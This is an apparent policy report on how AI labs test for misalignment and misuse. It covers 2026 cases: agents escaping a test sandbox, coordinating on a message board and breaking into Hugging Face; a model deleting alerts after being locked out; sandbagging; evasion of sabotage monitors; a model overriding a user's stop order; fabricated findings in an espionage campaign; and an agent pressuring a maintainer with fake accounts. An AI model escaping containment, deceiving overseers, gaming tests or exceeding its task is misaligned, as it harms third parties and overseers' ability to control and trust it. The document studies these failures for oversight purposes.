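| Training on a large group of coding tasks: episodes in which cheating earned a reward | About 0.06% |
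| Training on tasks shared with earlier models: episodes in which the model clearly misreported its own work | 0.18% |
| New computer tasks: runs with behaviour resembling cheating | About 15% |
| Computer tasks blocked by a login page: runs in which the model tried to guess a password | 100% |

The last row closely resembles the case of the office worker's agent. Every Claude model in the test tried to guess the login details in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 went further, in ways Anthropic considered more serious. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. It then checked all its computer-use environments and temporarily withdrew about half of them from future training because they rewarded cheating or made it easy.

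The rate of less than 0.01% doesn't contradict the 100%, because most responses in ordinary work don't involve a locked door. The rate is also per response, and a long task can contain hundreds of responses. If a task had 100, a rate of 0.01% could mean misconduct in up to 1% of tasks. The rate includes only the misconduct that the monitors caught. Anthropic reported the same upper limit for Opus 5, so the limit doesn't show which model behaves better.

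### Staged temptations, sabotage tests and interpretability

Testers can also invent a scenario in which a model could get around a restriction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put models in a fictional AI company as research agents. The agent had objected to an experiment that would stop another model from withdrawing its consent, and the project lead had overruled the objection. The agent could still alter the experiment's files before the run began.

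Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it from the team in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did, though many of them stopped or changed the experiment openly. Opus 4.6, for example, interfered in 13 runs and told the team each time. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another scenario might have produced a different ranking.

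Sabotage tests measure whether a model could carry out sabotage without being caught. Testers give the model an ordinary job and a secret side task, and a monitor tries to catch the side task. Because the model is following instructions, the result shows an ability rather than an inclination. On some of these tests, Mythos 5.1 evaded the monitor more successfully than any other model Anthropic tried. A model that is good at hiding its actions could also hide them during an audit, so this result affects how much the rest of the evidence can be trusted.

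Interpretability checks examine a model's internal activity for things it doesn't write down. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of crossing a line. Such evidence helps distinguish misalignment from what Google DeepMind calls a mistake, because the behaviour can look the same in both.

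Even combined, these methods missed important cases. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught the incidents in cyber evaluations that companies disclosed in 2026, and that its internal tests did not. By September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because the incidents had made it less certain.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test can distort evidence about both misuse and misalignment. It might refuse more requests for help with crimes and take fewer unauthorised actions than usual, making its safeguards and alignment look better than they are.

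A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. CSIS describes a case from research by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, in which a model taking a chemistry test found a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. The model reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly. Removing a model's refusals doesn't solve this problem, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like ignorance. Sandbagging on a weapons test could make a developer think the model needs no misuse safeguards, and on a sabotage test it could make a monitor look more effective than it is. Anthropic found little sign of sandbagging in Mythos 5.1.

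Researchers measure test awareness in several ways, and the results aren't comparable with each other:

- Asking models to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models sort transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Leading closed models also did well above chance.
- Searching what the model writes. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs.
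- Reading internal activity. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's figures for audit transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to affect a choice the model made. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, released in November, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% figure doesn't show whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on this. An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs told them in an added sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Fable 5.2, but only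 from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice did the work in a couple of days on one task and calls it tentative.

Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing written remarks about a test hardly changed open-weight models' answers, and another in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

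Some evaluators already trust their results less because models can notice that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that test awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and suspected that similar misbehaviour had gone undetected.

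### What 10,000 clean trials can prove

Testers could miss a rare fault even in a model that never recognises a test. Suppose a model has the same small chance, p, of doing something seriously bad in every session, and testers run 10,000 sessions without seeing it happen.

- Chance of 10,000 clean sessions: (1 − p)^10,000.
- Highest p at which a clean record still has a 5% chance: (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000.
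- Bad acts in a million sessions at that rate: 0.0003 × 1,000,000 = 300.

The testers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000, but a popular model could still commit 300 bad acts in every million sessions. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would need about three million clean sessions. Most of the models in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues had only 20 clean runs, which puts the limit at about 14%.

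In one of thousands of trials run by outside testers, Fable 5.1 got around the limits of a closed-off environment and read files it should not have had access to. The testers then searched their older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. It accepts that some behaviours are too rare to measure with any feasible number of audit sessions.

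The calculation also holds only if the test sessions resemble real ones and testers notice every bad act. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them, only 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions count as evidence, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 bad acts in a million real sessions. If it recognises every test, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

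### Why the same calculation fails for misuse

A random sample of ordinary sessions is at least a sensible place to start testing for misalignment, because honest users don't search for the one request that makes an agent misbehave. Attackers do, and random testing can easily miss what they find. Suppose one in a million possible prompts gets the model to explain how to make a weapon. Testers who try 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of finding one. But an attacker who finds one can use it every time and share it with others, however rare such prompts are.

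Anthropic's tests of prompt injection show how much the success rate per attempt can differ from the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once. The attacker in these tests is an outsider who plants instructions rather than a criminal user, but both search for an attack that works. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in 31 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on probes that look for planted instructions, the success rate per attempt fell by more than three-quarters, to 2.05%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success fell much less, to 18.

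Anthropic's attacker had trained on these same scenarios. Real attackers usually have a harder time because they rarely know the target so well and may get caught after repeated failures. A developer therefore needs to know how long a skilled attacker has to search, how much a successful method reveals, and whether anyone would notice the search. For this reason, red-team results for classifiers include the hours spent and the number of attempts. Developers still can't use these results to estimate how many crimes to expect, because nobody knows how many attackers there are or how hard they will try.

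### The model's own conduct during a crime

Neither kind of test measures much of what a model does of its own accord while it carries out a harmful instruction. A refusal test effectively ends when the model agrees to help, and a capability test's score usually reflects only how well the model did the job. Anthropic's influence-campaign test, for instance, scored how well the model ran the campaign. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, though nobody had asked them to.

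Most misalignment tests begin with a user who wants nothing harmful. Anthropic lists this as one of the blind spots of its audit, which mostly uses jailbreaks to look for misuse and doesn't currently examine subtler changes in the model's own behaviour after a jailbreak. Its February Risk Report did include a separate alignment assessment of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. That comes closer to filling this gap, but a model that is less inclined to refuse isn't necessarily helping with a crime when it is tested.

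Lynch and colleagues found behaviour of this kind in a scenario about fraud. The fictional founder of a failed company had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide the payment from his investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it sent the misleading figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, then passed information from the founder's laptop to a lawyer. It later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop taking actions.

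A refusal test would record that the model helped in both runs but miss that, in the second, it turned against its user and ignored an order to stop. Many people would approve of the warning, but an agent that overrides a fraudster could also override an honest person it wrongly suspects.

The same gap exists when a criminal tells his AI agent to steal some records that will sell. To cover this case, testers would have to let the agent accept the order, then watch which victim it chose, whether it did more damage than the theft required, and whether it stopped when the criminal told it to.

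## OpenAI's cyber-capable models in 2026: which safeguards were due

OpenAI treats hacking skill mainly as something a criminal could use, but its framework also lists safeguards against the model itself once that skill reaches the High level. Critics accused the company twice in 2026 of leaving those safeguards out. The first dispute, in February, was about how to interpret one line of the framework. The second came in July, after OpenAI tested how useful its models would be to an attacker and, during the testing, the models broke into another company without anyone asking them to.

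### GPT-5.3-Codex and the trigger clause

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software with little supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that day that the model "hits" that level, according to Fortune (2026), but the system card says only that OpenAI couldn't rule out High and applied the safeguards as a precaution. The model was the first to exceed OpenAI's warning thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In simulated networks it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But it solved none of the multi-stage exercises in a separate test run by the security company Irregular.

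OpenAI aimed most of those safeguards at users. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, scanned conversations, restricted suspicious accounts, and made frequent users of the riskiest functions verify their identity. It also had a monitoring system for misalignment inside the company, which reviewed employees' Codex sessions after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this system could not prevent harm and would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company explains how its safeguards address each route to severe harm.

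The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken its own rules. In the safeguards column of the framework's relevant row, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. In the risk column, it states that models able to get past its technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise its handling of every other risk.

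The Midas Project read the safeguards column by itself, so a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI read the two columns together, so the safeguards were due only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording ambiguous and promised to make the condition explicit in future versions. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project's legal claim, which OpenAI denied, depended on how the columns were read.

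### Which reading fits the text

The wording supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI attached conditions to other lines in the safeguards column, such as requiring biological safeguards "before external deployment", so that column was the obvious place for an autonomy condition on misalignment safeguards if OpenAI had wanted one. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which already suggests, as a "potential response", a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in a tracked category. On OpenAI's reading, the line in the cybersecurity row does little more than make that response a requirement.

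The purpose of the clause gives OpenAI a better argument. The framework calls the measures "risk-specific", and the only risk in the row that clearly comes from the model itself is the one that mentions autonomy. Staff are also supposed to choose safeguards by identifying the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm. If a model can't work alone for long, it may have no plausible way to take over its developer's systems.

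In practice, the two readings differ mostly in who has to prove what. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still have argued that the model was too limited to do the damage alone, because the framework accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as a defence against misalignment. But it would have had to support that argument with evidence in a Safeguards Report. On OpenAI's reading, the company owes no such report until someone establishes that the model has long-range autonomy.

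OpenAI had little evidence for or against long-range autonomy. It said it had no robust tests for it and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

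The system card contains evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI wrote that the results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That doesn't establish the ability defined in the framework, which has to be enough for a major attack without human direction. But OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule it out, while assuming that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it couldn't properly measure. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, the misalignment safeguards would have been due on either reading, at least for large-scale use inside OpenAI.

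One result from the same tests looks different after July. In an exercise about avoiding detection, the model set off too many alarms and was locked out. It then found access that the testers had left open by mistake, deleted the alerts and finished the task. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model kept trying similar methods. OpenAI called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft" and counted it as evidence of ability. The exercise called for evading defences, so the behaviour wasn't clearly misaligned, but it showed that the model would look for a way through the test equipment when the intended route was blocked.

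### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. Two models took part in the intrusion that followed. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, though the version in the test had reduced safeguards. The other was a research model of similar size, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

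During the test, the agents were supposed to be kept off the internet and isolated from each other. They got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board, and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
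| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they decide that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
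| 19 July | An alert about agents in OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI's investigation therefore began eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. The alert that prompted it concerned a later attack by agents in the hacking tests on OpenAI's own research systems. While looking into that attack, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced after its own discovery of the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

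The earlier warnings had not reached the people handling the incident. Staff who dealt with it on 5 July treated it as a security problem and repaired the affected service. Another team had seen some of the agents' communication in May, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't know how significant it was.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, and thought they had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. They believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked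 for a way to fool it.

In fact, OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. The agents broke into another company for no improvement in their scores.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents also took part more often when OpenAI gave them more compute for reasoning.

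### Seven hundred agents

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in, usually soon after finding it.

An average rate of misconduct would have misleadingly suggested a fairly rare fault, when an agent's behaviour depended heavily on whether it had met the other agents. The calculation for 10,000 clean trials assumes that one session doesn't affect the next. Once agents can recruit each other, testing them in isolation may reveal little about how they would behave as a group.

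The agents' written reasoning also helps settle whether this was misalignment or, in Google DeepMind's terms, a mistake. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the shared research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI quotes one agent noting that its task was to exploit the test's target, "not external HF". The agent paused, then continued when another agent on the message board told it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

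OpenAI traced part of this conduct to training. The research model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or getting around obstacles, and such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The case closely fits DeepMind's definition of misalignment, because the model could recognise that its conduct was wrong and faulty rewards had helped produce that conduct. Nobody had used the model to attack Hugging Face, so the case does not fit the definition of misuse.

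### A misuse test with the safeguards off

For ExploitGym, OpenAI reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, because it was measuring misuse risk and its framework calls for such tests to run with almost no refusals. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

Removing safeguards is sensible for measuring what a criminal could do, but a safeguard that stops a model from hacking for a criminal may also stop it from hacking on its own initiative. When OpenAI removed the protection against misuse, it also removed some of the protection against misalignment, and it gave the models a task that required them to attack something.

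OpenAI could have kept some of the missing safeguards on during these tests. Refusals and blocking classifiers would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't lower the model's score. OpenAI already used such monitors elsewhere, but not in these tests. In July, OpenAI said it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because the test measured cyber ability. It later found that its production guardrails would have flagged the conduct.

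With so little else in place, safety depended almost entirely on the isolated environment, in a test that selects for the ability to break through software barriers. Measuring ability also conflicts with keeping safeguards on in biology tests, but being good at virology doesn't make a model better at escaping its test environment.

At the High capability level, the framework's misalignment safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment, but the framework doesn't settle whether a capability test counts as deployment. Tens of thousands of agents is certainly large-scale, but only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model, and they used it for research rather than everyday work.

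Timing is also a problem. OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs largely from the results of its capability tests, so it may run the most dangerous tests before choosing the safeguards that would make them safer. Under the framework, staff are supposed to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and they may assess a model during development, but neither provision specifies which safeguards must be in place when a test is run.

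The February dispute resumed in July. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked independently for days. He said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. On OpenAI's own reading, a High model with that ability needs them. The company could still have argued that a test wasn't a large-scale internal deployment, but it could no longer easily argue that its models lacked autonomy.

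### What others called it

Hugging Face at first described something closer to misuse. Its disclosure of 16 July referred to an "agentic attacker" and considered whether the model was a jailbroken commercial one or an open-weight one without restrictions. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Misuse was a reasonable guess, because stolen credentials and copied data look the same whether or not a person ordered the intrusion. The evidence that no one had ordered it was in OpenAI's records, so for five days the public account pointed towards a human attacker.

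The OECD runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the attack to a "malfunction" and a failure of control and containment. A second entry on the same event, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), refers to "malfunction and unauthorized use". An AI system wrote the explanations in both entries, and the OECD says they don't represent its official views. "Unauthorized use" is a poor description, because OpenAI had authorised the test and no outsider was using the models. Someone counting misuse cases by searching for that phrase might include this one by mistake.

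"Malfunction" is accurate but broad, and it omits that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to more than a thousand transcripts, treated the event as a misalignment incident.

Their investigation was also limited. Two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and the company's own response. They can therefore support the misalignment label with evidence from the agents' reasoning, but they cannot judge whether OpenAI should have acted on the warnings in May and June. OpenAI could also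 remove confidential information from their report, although they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the deletions they had marked.

OpenAI's description of the event changed during the investigation. In July it called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and presented it mainly as a security matter. By 26 August, it described the models' actions as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot" about possible loss of control. The technical report was more reassuring, and called the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought the incident might be the last such warning.

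Calling the attack an "outlier" is hard to reconcile with some of OpenAI's other findings. Agents had gained access to a message board and the internet during training as early as May, and they rebuilt the board within days of losing it. The full attack may have needed an unusual combination of events, but the behaviour behind it had already happened more than once.

### Had the models already reached Critical?

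Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, critics asked whether the models had passed the top level of the framework. The answer mattered because OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has a suitable standard. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions without a person guiding it:

- It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them.
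- It can invent and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model seemed to meet the definition of Critical. Johnston thought so too on a plain reading, since the model had worked through a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI should explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly and said it was conducting a review.

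OpenAI has plenty of room to argue that the first condition was not met. As Johnston himself acknowledged, nobody outside the company could tell whether the flaws covered "all severity levels", and a test might require deeper control of an operating system than the intrusion had shown. The condition also refers to "many" systems, which hardly describes the systems of two companies.

It is harder for OpenAI to deny that the second condition was met. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they had even less guidance than the definition allows. OpenAI's technical report said that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI might still deny that the strategy was new, because much of the attack combined familiar steps such as using exposed passwords.

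The framework is also difficult to apply because it defines what "a model" can do, while hundreds of agents carried out the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that an agent working alone probably could not have reached. If the threshold applies to one agent working alone, the intrusion doesn't prove that either model was Critical. But the agents were copies of two models, and an attacker with enough money could also run many copies. The framework is about what attackers could do, so measuring a group of copies seems more useful than measuring a single agent.

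In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not give a separate rating for the research model. It had already shut that model down and locked away its weights without labelling it Critical, and by 25 July it had also stopped work on models derived from it.

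### Astra and the pause

The same announcement concerned a different model, Astra. After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has Critical ability. OpenAI stressed that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But a separate model from the same family had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

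On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also solved every task in a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because some of those answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two unknown flaws while taking it.

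OpenAI slowed development but didn't halt all of it. Its two-week pause in training began after the Hugging Face intrusion and before the Astra finding. On 7 August, it paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules and continued the rest. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run intended for future versions of Astra, and four days later it announced the Critical designation.

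Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were ready. This was a generous reading, because the framework uses the word "halt". OpenAI could reply that in early August it had only failed to rule out Critical, and that by September it had suitable safeguards, which it considered sufficient for release. The framework requires OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had one before it resumed the large run.

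In February, however, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. If OpenAI had followed the same practice with Astra, it would have stopped all further development on 7 August unless a Critical standard already existed. The precaution was much less burdensome in February, when it meant extra monitoring and identity checks for customers.

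At the Critical level, the argument about the trigger clause no longer matters, because the framework requires protection against both malicious people and misalignment, and the definition of Critical already includes the ability to act without human guidance. To protect against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also restricted access to the model's strongest hacking functions.

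### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most direct response to the July failure was to extend monitoring to tests as well as training. It also began grading agents more on how they complete a task, and giving them credit for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. New training exercises teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. These changes address the impossible tasks and the pressure from other agents that led to the intrusion, but OpenAI expects that future incidents may differ.

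OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. These rules should give the team that noticed the message board in May a way to alert the people responsible for security.

Responsibility for the framework may have become less clear. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), another AI-generated entry, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. That could weaken oversight or put the work closer to the people who train and test the models, but the entry isn't strong evidence for either.

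The framework rewrite that OpenAI announced in August may settle the February dispute. But in early November the disputed clause still appeared to be in force, with the wording that OpenAI had promised in February to clarify. The company and its critics could therefore have the same argument again about a model rated High.

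## Criminal users, hijacked agents, tampered models and insiders

Nobody had asked for the attack on Hugging Face, so "misalignment" describes it fairly well. The labels "misuse" and "misalignment" work less well when the intent and the action come partly from people and partly from a model. A spy can have a model carry out most of a break-in, and an honest tester can set a task that the model takes much too far. A stranger can plant an instruction for somebody else's agent, or an employee can tamper with a model before any customer sees it.

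### Spies who left most of the work to the model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its coding assistant, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

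Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. The spies kept four decisions for themselves:

- which organisations to attack;
- when to go from exploring a network to breaking into it;
- whether to use stolen passwords to get further in;
- which data to take and keep.

The model worked for hours between these decisions. In one example, it spent one to four hours preparing and carrying out an attack, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, it spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving which data to take.

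This is misuse even if the spies did little of the work, because they wanted the break-ins and chose the victims, unlike a criminal who asks an agent for any records that will sell. But the model decided which passwords to try on which systems and which documents were valuable. Someone who approves four hours of work after reading for ten minutes may not know everything they have approved. As these reviews get shorter, it becomes harder to attribute each step to the person's intent.

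Refusal training did not stop the campaign. The spies claimed to work for legitimate security companies and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Monitoring caught them only because the activity went on for so long, and by then some intrusions had succeeded. An identity check might have exposed the cover story sooner, though a government can probably set up a security company that passes one.

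Most safeguards against misalignment would have done little to stop this attack. A monitor that looks for actions the user didn't authorise would have found few, because the spies had authorised it. Anthropic couldn't restrict the model's permissions either, since the spies ran the tools it worked with.

The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Neither Anthropic nor the spies wanted this. It was either misalignment or a mistake within a misuse case, depending on whether the model had information showing that its claims were false. It also helped the victims, because the spies had to check the claims. Training a model to report its work honestly would remove this obstacle for the spies. This is a practical example of the conflict that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, since better alignment would have made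 the model more useful to them.

In 2025, Anthropic thought these fabrications were still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone approving the steps.

Anthropic responded to the espionage campaign by improving its cyber classifiers and starting to develop systems to detect autonomous attacks early. Both should make a similar campaign harder to run on its products. But Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, and a banned group can switch to running an open-weight model on its own computers.

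### An honest test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models partly through hacking exercises on simulated networks. In July 2026 it ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of those runs, in which agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

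AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It submitted the code, then used fake accounts to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

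AISI had asked the agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, so nobody intended the attack. But AISI had made the attack easier by leaving the internet connection open and switching off the developers' misuse classifiers to measure the models' full ability. Its errors in some of the instructions also led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within its limits. These errors explain only part of the behaviour, since agents also went too far in runs where they had everything they needed.

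Calling the attack misalignment requires evidence about whether Mythos 5 recognized that its targets were real people. It had described them as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it had no way to tell that they were real, the attack would count as a mistake under Google DeepMind's scheme. In August, AISI called the evidence on this point mixed.

### What the replays found

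UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people set. On that definition, the attack was an alignment failure even if the model was confused about its targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also treats the attack as a question of alignment. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

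In AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the "mistake" explanation directly by replaying the episode from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps, with another program simulating the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt anyone and whether the exercise allowed it.

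After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even after 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited attacking, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

If a false belief about the maintainer had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. The replays therefore make "mistake" a poor description of Mythos 5's behaviour, though what it knew during the original run is still somewhat uncertain. An instruction from the user might also have worked better than a line in a summary.

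Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked under conditions where they said an attack would do harm. That result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

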